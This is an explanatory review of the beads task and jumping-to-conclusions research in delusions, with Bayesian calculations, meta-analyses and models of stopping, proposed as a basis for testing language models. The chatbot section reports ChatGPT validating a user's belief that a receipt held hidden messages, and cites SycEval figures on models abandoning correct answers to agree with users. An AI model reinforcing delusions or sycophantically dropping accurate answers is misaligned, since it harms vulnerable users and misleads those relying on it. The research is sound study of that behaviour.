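# Testing whether language models share the evidence-gathering biases linked to delusions

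## Delusions, the beads task and the question about chatbots

A delusion is a belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. Delusions are best known as a symptom of schizophrenia, and Garety and colleagues (2011) report in *Jumping to conclusions* that about three-quarters of people with that diagnosis have them. They also occur in bipolar disorder and severe depression. Since the late 1980s, psychologists have asked whether people with delusions gather and weigh evidence differently from other people. They have mainly used a game with two jars of coloured beads, in which people with delusions decide, on average, after seeing fewer beads than others do. Researchers can give a written version of this game to a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot such as ChatGPT. A practical reason to do so is that people now take suspicions and odd coincidences to chatbots and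 ask what they mean.

*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) presents psychiatry's two standard definitions of a delusion side by side. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in the face of conflicting evidence. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 adds that the belief is not normal in the person's culture. Neither definition requires the belief to be false. Dudley (1996), in *Reasoning biases and delusions*, explains that falsity would be a poor test because a person with delusional jealousy may have a partner who really is unfaithful. Clinicians also seldom investigate what patients tell them, so in practice they judge a belief by how implausible it sounds and how little evidence supports it. Dudley's example is someone who feels watched by the police because the street lamp outside the room flickers, which would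 not be evidence of surveillance even if the police were watching.

### The beads task

Ross, McKay and colleagues (2015), in *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task?*, describe the version of the task that started the clinical research. The experimenter shows the participant two jars, one with 85 pink beads and 15 green, the other with the numbers reversed. The experimenter then hides the jars and presents beads one at a time, apparently from one of them. After each bead, the participant either says which jar it is or asks to see another bead. Researchers count how many beads the participant asks to see before choosing, a measure called *draws to decision*. They usually score a choice after one or two beads as *jumping to conclusions*.

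Each bead goes back into the jar after the participant sees it, so the proportions stay the same and the tenth bead is as informative as the first. The instructions also make the two jars equally likely at the start. In *The Stress of the Street for Patients With Persecutory Delusions*, for example, participants heard that a computer would pick one of the jars at random.

The experimenter has usually fixed the order of the beads beforehand, without telling the participants. Everyone therefore gets the same evidence in the same order, so any difference in draws to decision must come from the participants. In one of Dudley's trials, the first ten beads were A A A B A A A A A B, where A is the more common colour in the jar. Someone who decides after two beads never sees the contrary bead in fourth place.

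Some versions record more than the final choice. In an online one, *Jumping to conclusions: Beads task*, participants report after every bead which jar they favour, how confident they are on a four-step scale from "guessed" to "100% confident", and whether they want to submit a decision or see another bead. The favoured jar and the confidence rating reflect *inference*, which is drawing a conclusion from the evidence collected so far. The request for another bead reflects *sampling*, which is choosing what evidence to collect, and a person can be good at one of these but unusual at the other.

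### What a bead is worth

The beads task suits this kind of research because every step has a correct answer, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before the first bead is drawn, the odds that the jar is the mostly pink one are 1 to 1.

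A pink bead has a probability of 0.85 if the jar is mostly pink and 0.15 if it is mostly green. Dividing one by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other:

likelihood ratio = 0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.67

Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After one pink bead the odds are 5.67 to 1, a probability of 0.85. A second pink bead multiplies the odds by 5.67 again, to about 32 to 1, or 0.97, and a third takes them to about 182 to 1, or 0.995. A green bead divides the odds by 5.67, which cancels one pink bead. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the numbers of pink and green beads drawn, not on the total.

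Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale. The *log odds* are the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

log odds on the pink jar = (pink beads − green beads) × log(0.85 / 0.15)

With natural logarithms, each pink bead adds about 1.73 and each green bead subtracts the same amount. If the jars had not been equally likely at the start, we would also add the log of the starting odds. Many experiments also use a harder pair of jars with a 60:40 split, where the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and each bead shifts the total by about 0.41.

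| Lead of one colour | 85:15 jars, log odds | 85:15 jars, probability | 60:40 jars, log odds | 60:40 jars, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bead | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 2 beads | 3.47 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 3 beads | 5.20 | 0.995 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 4 beads | 6.94 | 0.999 | 1.62 | 0.84 |
| 6 beads | 10.41 | 0.99997 | 2.43 | 0.92 |

One bead from the easy jars (85:15) gives a little more evidence than four from the hard jars (60:40). A lead of six beads of one colour makes the answer almost certain with the easy jars, but leaves about a one in twelve chance of being wrong with the hard ones. The hard jars require a lead of nine to reach the confidence that two beads of the same colour give with the easy jars.

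*Hopping, skipping or jumping to conclusions?* (Fine, Gardner and colleagues, 2007) gives a sequence of twenty beads that experimenters use to see how people respond when the evidence changes direction. The first ten contain eight of colour A and two of colour B, and the second ten contain two of A and eight of B. With 85:15 jars, the probability that the jar is mostly A is above 0.9999 after the first ten beads, but exactly one half after all twenty, because there are then ten of each colour. Intuition can wrongly suggest at that point that the jar is mostly B.

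The table also shows that the risk of "jumping to conclusions" depends on the jars. A participant who sees two pink beads from the easy jars and says "pink" will be right about 97 times in 100. That decision may be quicker than other people's, but the arithmetic alone does not make it foolish. With the 60:40 jars, deciding after two matching beads leaves nearly one chance in three of being wrong.

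### The 1988 result

In 1988, Huq, Garety and Hemsley gave the task to 15 patients with active delusions, 15 patients with other psychiatric disorders and 15 controls, according to *A Proposed Probabilistic Method for Distinguishing Between Delusions and Other Environmental Judgements* (Arul, Lee and Marzen, 2021). The deluded patients, all diagnosed with schizophrenia, asked for fewer beads before choosing and were more certain of their judgements.

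The gap in draws was large. Fine and colleagues put it at 0.94 standard deviations against the psychiatric controls and 1.00 against the non-psychiatric ones. Summaries of the study differ slightly on where the difference lay. Dudley describes it as a difference from psychiatric controls, while Fine and colleagues list the study among those with a significant difference from non-psychiatric controls. This matters little because the two effects are nearly equal. The small sample is a bigger worry, because with 15 people per group, an estimate of 1.00 is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.75 standard deviations.

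Dudley reports that in a 1991 follow-up by Garety, Hemsley and Wessely, deluded patients with schizophrenia asked for 2.4 beads on average and healthy controls for 5.4. The sequence in that study opened with three pink beads, so the probability that they came from the mostly pink jar was already 0.97 after two beads and 0.995 after three. By Bayes' rule, the healthy controls' behaviour is the more surprising, because they kept asking when the answer was close to certain. There was no penalty for asking for more beads, which may be reason enough. The finding is a difference between groups and does not show that the deluded patients miscalculated the probabilities. Later studies have supported the finding that deluded patients ask for fewer beads much better than the finding that they are more certain.

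### From a quick decision to a fixed belief

The result attracted attention because Garety and her colleagues proposed that the same habit helps delusions to form when people reason about stranger things than beads. They described a reasoning style marked by "early acceptance and, to a lesser extent, the early rejection of hypotheses".

Garety and colleagues start from the observation that odd experiences are common. Between 5 and 30 per cent of the general population have psychotic experiences such as hearing a voice, and most of them never need care. On this account, they differ from patients in the explanation they settle on. One person who hears a voice might wonder about tiredness or stress and let the matter rest, while another concludes that the voice comes from outside and is about them. People who accept the first explanation that occurs to them, without considering alternatives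 or looking for more information, are more likely to settle on an explanation like the second person's. Haste would then be one contributor to delusions, alongside anxiety, isolation and existing beliefs about oneself and others.

The same article reprints a former patient's account, which shows how this might feel. The writer describes walking past people in the street and listening for comments: "Every 'him' or 'he' was now a hit". When a woman looked hard at him, hurried after her partner and called out "Hey", he couldn't hear the rest of her sentence and concluded that it must have been about him. People in a busy street often say "he", so the word is nearly as likely when nobody is talking about the listener as when somebody is. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, the log of that ratio is close to zero, and even a hundred such words should add very little evidence. In the beads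 task, participants are told the proportions in the jars, but a listener in the street has to guess how likely the word is in each case.

The hypothesis does not easily explain why delusions persist. A person who both accepts and rejects ideas early should drop a delusion as quickly as they adopted it, but delusions are by definition hard to shift. Garety and colleagues answer that haste goes together with low *belief flexibility*, meaning that the person produces few alternative explanations and does not consider that they might be mistaken, so they do not reconsider their conclusion. That is a reasonable reply, though it relies heavily on a second trait. Whether hasty reasoning causes delusions at all was still contentious when Fine and colleagues reviewed the question.

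### Why the question now extends to chatbots

If delusions come partly from settling too soon on a poor explanation, a second opinion ought to help. A growing number of people get that second opinion from a chatbot. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) mention a user who asked ChatGPT to scan a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages. ChatGPT agreed that the receipt needed a full analysis and listed supposed references to the user's mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

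Such cases led to the term *AI-associated delusions* for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use, with no claim that the chatbot caused them. Augustin and colleagues state that no reported case has established a causal link. People who are already becoming ill may well turn to chatbots more. No one knows how many people are affected. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that this is roughly 560,000 people, but point out that no one outside the company has validated the figure and that it does not show how many of them had delusions connected with the chatbot.

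Suppose a user doing the beads task has seen one pink bead and describes it to a chatbot, which replies that the jar is probably the mostly pink one. The reply adds no evidence, so the probability is still 0.85. A user who treats the reply as a second pink bead will raise it to 0.97 after seeing only one bead. A useful chatbot would suggest drawing again, or ask how often a pink bead turns up in the other jar. A chatbot that itself settled on a jar after one or two beads would do neither, and so could not correct the same habit in the user.

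Experiments are needed to find out whether language models have any such habit, because the reply about the receipt has several possible explanations. The model may have stopped gathering evidence too early, without checking whether a second receipt from the same restaurant had the same "messages". It may have given too much weight to ordinary printed characters. Or it may have gone along with what the user evidently believed.

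*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Au Yeung and colleagues trace it to a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers that score well. Raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs, accurate or not, and the model learns this preference. Augustin and colleagues note that writers on AI-associated delusions often extend the word to emotional mirroring and the elaboration of a user's ideas. This broader use makes it easy to blame every bad reply on sycophancy.

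Sycophancy is a separate fault from misjudging evidence, because a model can have either one without the other. If a model and a user have both seen the same three pink beads drawn from one of the 85:15 jars, and the user insists that the jar is mostly green, the correct probability for the pink jar is still 0.995, because the user's conviction adds no evidence. A sycophantic model may give that answer when the user offers no opinion and abandon it when the user does. Au Yeung and colleagues report that in SycEval, a test built on mathematical and medical questions, models gave up a correct answer to match a user's mistaken belief in 14.66 per cent of cases. A model that overrates evidence, by contrast, will read too much into a receipt even when the user has said nothing about hidden messages.

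When a user already suspects that a coincidence means something, sycophancy and overrating evidence both push the model towards agreeing, so the transcript looks the same either way. If the user is sceptical, a sycophantic model should play the coincidence down too, while a model that overrates evidence should still treat it as significant.

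## Deciding which human findings are firm enough to use

A language model's choice of a jar after two beads is relevant to delusions only if hasty choices are linked to delusions in people. After more than thirty years of studies, that link is less settled than the popularity of the beads task suggests. People with *psychosis*, a state that involves delusions, hallucinations or both, ask for fewer beads on average, but researchers still disagree about how much of this difference is related to delusions.

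### How large the difference is

Dudley, Taylor and colleagues (2015), in *Psychosis, Delusions and the “Jumping to Conclusions” Reasoning Bias*, collected 55 studies and pooled the ones that made the same comparison. They converted each difference in the number of draws before a decision to standard deviations, which puts studies with different jars on the same scale.

| Comparison | Studies | Participants | Gap in standard deviations | Gap in beads |
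|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis against healthy people | 33 | 1,935 | 0.53 | 1.4 |
| Psychosis against other mental health problems | 13 | 667 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Psychosis with delusions against psychosis without | 8 | 456 | 0.29 | 0.6 |

The gap between patients and healthy people is about half as large as in the 1988 study, and the two groups overlap heavily. If the number of beads requested followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen patient would ask for fewer beads than a randomly chosen healthy person about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

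The pooled studies show a similar difference in how many people chose after one or two beads: 48 per cent of patients and 29 per cent of healthy people. A hasty choice is about 1.7 times as likely in a patient as in a healthy person, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that someone has psychosis by about 1.7. For comparison, drawing one bead in the 60:40 version of the task multiplies the odds in favour of one jar by 1.5. Haste in the beads task is therefore weak evidence about any one person, even if the average difference is real.

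The average difference is probably real, since almost 90 per cent of the 33 studies found a difference in the same direction despite varying in country and method. Its size is less certain. Reliably detecting a gap of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group, and 31 of the 33 studies had fewer. Only three studies reported that the person running the task didn't know who was a patient, so experimenters' expectations may have influenced some results. Dudley and colleagues saw no sign that journals had left negative studies unpublished, but their check can miss researchers who try several measures and report only the one that worked. Ross and colleagues searched the literature in 2014 and found no beads study that directly repeated an earlier one, registered its plan in advance or gave open access to its raw data.

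One of the largest patient samples since then produced a much smaller gap. Pytlik, Soll and colleagues (2020), in *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders*, tested 300 patients and 51 healthy controls on a version of the task in which a fisherman catches fish from one of two ponds, with colours in the proportion 80:20. After one or two fish, 53 per cent of the patients had chosen a pond, compared with 41 per cent of the controls. The patients' odds of choosing this early were 1.66 times the controls' (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 3.02). The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, but excludes the ratio of 3.82 that Dudley and colleagues had calculated from earlier studies.

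The patients in this study were about as hasty as patients usually are, but the controls were hastier than usual. Pytlik and colleagues suggest that the fish version may make healthy people deliberate more. Deliberating could lead them to stop early, because two fish of the same colour from these ponds give odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Patients and controls also gave nearly the same probabilities when asked, at 67 per cent for both groups after the first fish and 71 and 73 per cent after the second. The patients who chose early therefore do not seem to have done so because they read more into each fish than the controls did.

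### Delusions or psychosis in general

The most direct way to tie haste to delusions is to compare patients with psychosis who currently have delusions with those who don't. As the table shows, the two groups differ by only 0.6 of a bead, and Dudley and colleagues rated the evidence for this difference as low quality. They also looked for a link between haste and the severity of delusions in 818 patients. The correlation was about −0.1, too weak to distinguish from zero.

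Two other teams pooled much of the same literature and reached different conclusions. *'Jumping to conclusions' data-gathering bias in psychosis and other psychiatric disorders* (So, Siu and colleagues, 2016) screened 6,864 articles and analysed 46 studies. According to *Fast and slow thinking in distressing delusions* (Ward and Garety, 2019), the 2016 analysis found too few good comparisons of patients with and without delusions to tell whether haste is linked to delusions in particular, and concluded only that haste is common across psychotic groups with varied symptoms. The haste did not extend to depression.

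Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan (2017), in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, defined their groups more narrowly and found 35 usable studies of hasty decisions. Patients with schizophrenia and current delusions made hastier decisions than patients with schizophrenia but no current delusions, who were no hastier than healthy people. People with delusions as part of another illness were as hasty as the patients with both schizophrenia and delusions. In these results, haste is associated with delusions rather than with a diagnosis of schizophrenia.

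Haste does not seem to depend only on current delusions. Rauschenberg, Reininghaus and colleagues (2021), in *The jumping to conclusions reasoning bias as a cognitive factor*, cite studies in which it remained stable after patients' symptoms had gone. Dudley and colleagues think haste may be a lasting trait that makes people prone to delusions, which would explain why patients between episodes are still somewhat hasty. Both teams find more haste in patients with current delusions, though Ward and Garety call the difference small. The evidence supports a link with psychosis and, more tentatively, a modest additional link with delusions. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* describes jumping to conclusions as "unique to delusional psychosis", which this evidence does not support.

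### People with delusion-like ideas but no diagnosis

Many psychologists see delusions as the far end of a range found across the whole population. If so, *delusion-prone* people, who score high on a questionnaire of delusion-like ideas but have no psychotic illness, should also decide early. The usual questionnaire is the Peters et al. Delusions Inventory, which includes questions such as "Do you ever feel as if there is a conspiracy against you?"

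Ross and colleagues obtained the raw data from 2,238 people in 38 samples, to avoid relying on the results the original researchers had chosen to publish. People who scored higher for delusion-like ideas asked for slightly fewer beads. The correlation was −0.10, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation between people. A newer analysis, *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), covers 42 studies and 7,604 people and reports no meaningful relationship, either overall or within any group. People with current delusions were still hastier than the general population. Either haste has little to do with delusion-like ideas, or the questionnaires and tasks measure one or both of them badly.

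So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, give some reason to doubt the questionnaire. They tested 28 patients with delusions, 35 delusion-prone people and 32 others. With the 85:15 jars, the patients asked for 1.75 beads on average, the delusion-prone people for 5.20 and the others for 4.03. Only 20 per cent of the delusion-prone group chose a jar after one or two beads, compared with 53 per cent of the people who were not delusion-prone. But the delusion-prone group also endorsed more delusion-like beliefs than the patients did, 10.0 against 7.1, so a high score on the questionnaire evidently does not put a person close to having a clinical delusion.

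The same participants also did the task with the 60:40 jars, where each bead is much weaker evidence. The delusion-prone people asked for about four more beads and the others for nearly three more, but the patients asked for only half a bead more. The first bead in the 60:40 sequence was blue and the second was red. When 64 per cent of the patients chose after one bead, the likelier jar had a probability of only 0.60, and for anyone who chose after two, the jars were equally likely. Choosing so early is much harder to defend here than with the 85:15 jars.

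### Intelligence and the order of events

The patients in So and Kwok's study had about three years less education than the other two groups, so their haste may reflect general ability. Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues (2021) examined this in *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability*, which covered 817 patients in their first episode of psychosis and 1,294 people from the same areas, all from the European EU-GEI project. Everyone did the 60:40 task once and took a short intelligence test. The researchers compared the gap in draws between the groups before and after adjusting for IQ, and estimated that IQ accounted for 79 per cent of it. Patients with worse delusions were no hastier than other patients.

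Genetic data were consistent with this. People with more of the gene variants associated with high IQ asked for more beads, while the variants associated with schizophrenia did not predict draws. Tripoli and colleagues suggest that haste in psychosis may reflect a general cognitive impairment. The 79 per cent figure depends on the assumption that low IQ comes first and causes the haste. But an episode of psychosis could lower both a person's test score and their patience with beads, in which case the figure would overstate the role of IQ. Among the people without psychosis, those who reported more psychotic-like experiences chose earlier even after the adjustment.

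Another part of the same project found that IQ left much more of the haste unexplained. Henquet, van Os and colleagues (2022), in *A replication study of JTC bias, genetic liability for psychosis*, tested 1,261 patients, 1,282 of their siblings without the illness, and 1,525 healthy people. They measured haste by whether people chose after a single bead, which 52 per cent of patients, 43 per cent of siblings and 17 per cent of healthy people did. The differences remained large after they adjusted for education and cognitive ability. Since the siblings were not ill, neither illness nor medication can explain their haste. Intelligence seems to explain a good part of the group difference, but the two studies' results differ so widely on the size of that part that any single percentage deserves little trust.

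The same problem will affect tests of language models. A small model may choose a jar early for the same reason that it gets other probability questions wrong, so comparisons between models need a separate measure of general ability.

To show that haste contributes to delusions, researchers would have to measure it before the delusions appear. Rauschenberg and colleagues analysed NEMESIS-2, a Dutch survey that interviewed the same people about every three years. Among those with a history of depression, anxiety or mania who also had one or two psychotic experiences, people who made a hasty decision had a 3.8 times higher relative risk of progressing to more serious symptoms, but the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 18.6. For persistent symptoms, the relative risk was 12.7 times higher, with an interval from 0.7 to 239.6. Neither result was statistically significant.

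Rauschenberg and colleagues defend taking the results seriously by comparing them to a lottery ticket with a 90 per cent chance of winning, which most people would buy. This misreads the p-value of 0.10, which means that data at least this extreme would turn up about one time in ten if there were no effect, not that an effect is 90 per cent likely to exist. The interviewers also gave the beads task only in the last of the three waves, so the survey cannot show that the haste came first. A later review, *Active information sampling in health and disease*, still lists this as a question for future research. Evidence from treatment gives the causal theory little support either. *On the multi-causal nature of jumping to conclusions in psychosis* (Moritz, Wille and colleagues, 2025) notes that therapies aimed at reasoning biases reduce symptoms, but reduce haste less than they should if they worked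 mainly by reducing it.

### Bias against disconfirmatory evidence and liberal acceptance

Psychologists have proposed that delusions survive contrary facts because of a *bias against disconfirmatory evidence*, a failure to lower confidence in an interpretation when new facts count against it. Haste alone does not explain this persistence. *Interventions for Cognitive Biases in Schizophrenia* describes the usual test, in which a participant reads three-sentence stories and, after each sentence, rates how plausible four interpretations are. One interpretation turns out to be true and one is absurd. The other two are *lures*, which look plausible at first and become implausible as the story goes on.

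An invented example shows how the scoring works. The three sentences are:

1. A man is peering through the window of a parked car.
2. He pulls at the door handle and swears.
3. His own keys are lying on the driver's seat.

A careful reader might give ratings like these, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Interpretation | Role | After sentence 1 | After sentence 2 | After sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
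| He is trying to steal the car | Emotional lure | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| He is thinking of buying a similar car | Neutral lure | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| He has locked himself out of his car | True | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| He thinks the car is a telephone box | Absurd | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This reader lowers the rating of theft by five points between the first sentence and the last. A participant who lowers it by only one point, to 5, would show a bias against disconfirmatory evidence. Leaving the true interpretation at 6 after the third sentence would show the corresponding bias against *confirmatory* evidence.

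The same ratings are used to score *liberal acceptance*, which means accepting an explanation with less support than others require. A participant who gives the telephone box a 4 would score high. The measure is rather indirect, because someone may also rate an absurd interpretation too highly through inattention or a habit of avoiding the bottom of the scale.

Mclean and colleagues found eight studies of the bias against disconfirmatory evidence, seven of the bias against confirmatory evidence and six of liberal acceptance. Patients with schizophrenia who had current delusions showed more of all three than those who did not. Ward and Garety caution that the effect for disconfirmatory evidence was small, that the stories and scoring varied between studies, and that several of the eight studies were not designed to compare patients with and without delusions.

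They also describe a later study, with 43 deluded patients, that changes how the bias should be interpreted. An analysis of patterns across all the ratings found that severely deluded patients differed from other groups only in their use of new information. They rated disproved interpretations too high and confirmed ones too low. These patients therefore underuse both confirming and disconfirming facts, rather than being especially resistant to contrary ones. Their *evidence weight*, the factor by which a reasoner multiplies the log likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence, would be below the correct value of 1. A test that used only disconfirming facts would miss this and could wrongly suggest stubbornness about one favoured idea.

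In *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics*, Samson, Livet and colleagues (2024) compared the strength of the research on different biases. They graded 128 results from 16 meta-analyses by sample size, precision, consistency, signs of publication bias and attention to confounding factors. They rated the evidence for haste in patients on data-gathering tasks, such as the beads task, as moderate quality, with medium to large effects. They found no good-quality evidence for the bias against disconfirmatory evidence, but this reflects how little research there is and does not show that the bias is absent.

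Inflexibility about one's own beliefs was graded higher than either. But the main interview for measuring it includes a question about whether patients could be mistaken about their delusion. Samson and colleagues point out that this overlaps with the symptom itself.

### Early stopping and illusions of causality

The stories and the beads both have an answer, but people also see connections where there are none, a tendency called *illusory pattern perception*. One form is the illusion of causality, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. Moreno-Fernández, Blanco and Matute (2021) asked in *The tendency to stop collecting information is linked to illusions of causality* whether people who decide early on the beads task are also more prone to this illusion.

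They told 100 adults, recruited online, to imagine that they were doctors judging whether a drug cured the crises of a rare disease. The participants looked at patients' records in blocks of nine and decided after each block whether to see more. In every block, six patients had taken the drug and four of them recovered, while three had not taken it and two of them recovered:

recovery with the drug − recovery without it = 4/6 − 2/3 = 0

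The drug therefore did nothing, and the correct rating of its effectiveness was 0 out of 100. The average rating was 43, and only ten people noticed that there was no relationship. People who had asked for fewer beads gave the drug higher ratings, with a correlation of −0.28. In a second study, 61 psychology students could stop after any record, and the correlation was −0.33.

In both studies, the number of records a person had looked at did not explain the link between drawing few beads and giving the useless drug high ratings. The data therefore did not support the explanation that hasty people looked at too few records to see that the drug was useless. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues suggest that uneven weighting may be responsible, because people tend to give most weight to cases in which the supposed cause and the effect both occur. If someone double-counts each patient who took the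 drug and recovered, the difference in recovery rates becomes 8/10 − 2/3, or about 0.13, and a useless drug appears to work. Looking at more records in the same proportions would not correct this mistake. This possibility is a reason to measure weighting separately from stopping, though the participants came from the general population and the studies did not measure delusions.

### Four problems with the tasks

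Doherty, Ross and Balzan (2026), in *Methodological limitations of jumping to conclusions tasks*, give four reasons why drawing few beads may not mean what researchers have taken it to mean. One is that the usual cut-off for a hasty decision, two beads, is the same for every pair of jars, although two matching beads are much stronger evidence with some pairs than with others. The haste also does not appear on some other tasks. Moritz and colleagues report that patients with schizophrenia were, if anything, more cautious than controls on the box task, a task designed to be simpler.

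Poor attention, motivation and understanding can also produce low scores. In So and Kwok's 85:15 sequence, the first three beads were orange, and 26 of the 28 patients had chosen a jar by the second bead. Six patients chose the wrong jar, so at least four of them must have picked the mostly black jar after seeing only orange beads. Hasty reasoning about probability cannot explain that, but misunderstanding the game or not caring about the result could.

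Moritz and colleagues tried to prevent such confusion with a video that showed the jars, the draws and the instructions, but 24 per cent of their 801 participants from the general population still answered illogically, rushed, skipped instructions or failed attention checks. Confusion does not seem to explain everything, however. People with more paranoid thoughts were still hastier after the researchers removed careless participants and matched the groups for age, sex and education. Dudley and colleagues also found a larger gap between patients and healthy people in studies with practice or repeated trials, although practice would probably shrink a gap caused by misunderstanding. The wording of the instructions and payment for correct answers can also change how many beads people ask for.

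The beads task is also unlike ordinary life because it relies on stated probabilities. *A novel approach to assessing the jumping to conclusions bias* describes a version based on everyday situations, tested on 253 people without a diagnosis. Participants found the scenarios more realistic and engaging than the beads, but neither task correlated with psychotic experiences, so the added realism did not reveal a link in this study.

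The remaining problem is that people can get the same score using different strategies. One participant may stop at three beads because the odds are good enough, another because three in a row looks convincing, and a third because they want to finish the session. A count of draws can't distinguish these explanations, though computational models of the task can separate some of them.

### Which biases can support a test

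A bias is more useful for testing language models when studies firmly link it to delusions and when the test has a correct answer that doesn't depend on those studies. If Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, a model that answers differently is wrong even if the link with delusions turns out to be weaker than it now looks.

| Rank | Bias | Evidence in people | Correct answer for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
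| 1 | Jumping to conclusions | Moderate-quality evidence for psychosis, weaker for delusions in particular | Exact probability after every bead |
| 2 | Bias against disconfirmatory evidence | Eight studies, with a small effect specific to delusions | Direction of change, but no exact rating |
| 3 | Illusions of causality | Two studies link them to early stopping in the general population | Exact, because the drug has no effect |
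| 4 | Liberal acceptance | Six studies with an indirect measure | Absurd interpretations should rate near zero |

Jumping to conclusions is by far the firmest finding. The bias against disconfirmatory evidence ranks second because research on it has compared patients with and without delusions. Illusions of causality rank third; their tasks have a better-defined answer, but that matters less here than the patient comparison. Liberal acceptance ranks last because its few studies rely on ratings that have several other explanations.

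Even for the top-ranked bias, drawing few beads from the easy 85:15 jars is weak evidence, since 29 per cent of healthy people also decide within two beads. A better test would give the model both the 85:15 and the 60:40 jars and check whether it asks for more beads when each bead is less informative. The patients in So and Kwok's study hardly increased their draws. Twenty-eight patients are too few to establish this as a feature of delusions, but a model that behaved the same way would be making a mistake regardless.

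## Telling apart the causes of an early decision

Suppose a patient with delusions and a language model each see one pink bead from the 85:15 jars and say that the jar is mostly pink. They could have given the same answer for different reasons. The patient may have overrated the bead, treating the pink jar as almost certain. The language model may have correctly put the probability at 0.85 and treated that as good enough. Either may also have answered more or less at random, or acted as if another bead were not worth the trouble of drawing. What would help depends on the reason. Seeing more beads would help someone who stops too soon, but would make someone who overrates every bead even more overconfident.

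### Belief, threshold and noise

Researchers separate these explanations by adding a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, to the log-odds arithmetic of the beads task. Baker, Konova and colleagues (2019), in *A distinct inferential mechanism for delusions in schizophrenia*, use this equation for the belief after each new bead:

new belief = (prior weight × old belief) + (evidence weight × log likelihood ratio)

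Beliefs are in log odds, so zero means the jars are equally likely and a positive number means the pink jar is more likely. Under Bayes' rule, the prior weight and the evidence weight are both 1. An evidence weight of 2 makes each bead count double. A prior weight below 1 makes the influence of earlier beads fade, and one above 1 makes it grow.

The stopping threshold is the level of belief at which the person chooses a jar. A threshold of 0.95 is 2.94 in log odds. One pink bead from the 85:15 jars adds 1.73, and a second brings the total to 3.47, which passes the threshold. A person who weights the beads correctly and has this threshold therefore stops when one colour leads by two beads.

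People do not always take the action they think best, so most of these computational models include some randomness. After each bead there are three possible actions: say "pink", say "green" or draw again. Each has a value, which is the payoff the person can expect from it, and a common rule turns values into probabilities:

probability of an action = exp(value / noise) ÷ (sum of exp(value / noise) over all three actions)

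When the noise is close to zero, the person nearly always takes the best action. When the noise is very large, each action has a probability of one third. Two of the three actions end the trial, so a person choosing completely at random sees 1.5 beads on average and names the wrong jar half the time. Random choices therefore look hasty even if the person has no preference for deciding early.

| Reasoner, with 85:15 jars | Usual stopping point | Stated probability when stopping |
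|---|---|---|
| Correct weights, threshold of 0.95 | Lead of two beads | 0.97, which is correct |
| Evidence weight of 2, threshold of 0.95 | One bead | 0.97, when 0.85 is correct |
| Correct weights, threshold of 0.80 | One bead | 0.85, which is correct |
| Correct weights, high cost for each bead | One bead | 0.85, which is correct |
| Correct weights, extreme noise | 1.5 beads on average | Correct, but half the choices are wrong |

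The number of draws alone does not show whether a person overweights evidence or has a low threshold. With a prior weight of 1, the person stops when the evidence multiplied by its weight reaches the threshold, so doubling the weight has the same effect on draws as halving the threshold in log odds. This is true for every pair of jars, so adding harder jars does not solve the problem. Asking for probabilities does solve it, provided that people act on the beliefs they report. The experimenter can also decide how many beads the person sees and then ask for a probability, because the threshold then has no effect.

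The prior weight cannot explain a choice after a single bead. If the jars start out equally likely, the starting log odds are zero, and multiplying them by any weight changes nothing. From the second bead on, the effect can be large. With a prior weight of 0.4, even an endless run of pink beads never takes the log odds above 2.89, so a person with a threshold of 0.95 would never decide.

A low threshold and a high cost per bead give identical rows in the table. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the cost per bead or the penalty for a mistake. A person should respond to the change only if they are weighing costs rather than applying a fixed threshold.

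### When stopping after one bead is rational

If beads cost something, there is a best number to draw, and it is sometimes one. That number depends on the price of a bead as a share of the difference in payment between a right and a wrong answer.

After one pink bead from the 85:15 jars, saying "pink" has a 0.15 chance of being wrong. The alternative is to go on until one colour leads by two, when the chance of error is:

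0.15² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.0225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.03

The next step is to find how many more beads this takes on average. The second bead has the same colour as the first with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and the person then has a lead of two and stops. With probability 0.255 the colours are level instead. One more bead, whatever its colour, then restores a lead of one, which puts the person back at the start with two extra beads used. If D is the average number of further draws:

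D = 1 + 0.255 × (1 + D)

D = 1.255 / 0.745 ≈ 1.68

Going on therefore lowers the chance of error by about 0.12 and takes an average of 1.68 more beads, a reduction of 0.071 per bead. Stopping at once is best if each bead costs more than about 7 per cent of the loss from a wrong answer, or about 71p if a right answer pays £10 and a wrong one pays nothing. Waiting for a lead of three is worthwhile only if each bead costs less than about 1.6 per cent of that loss.

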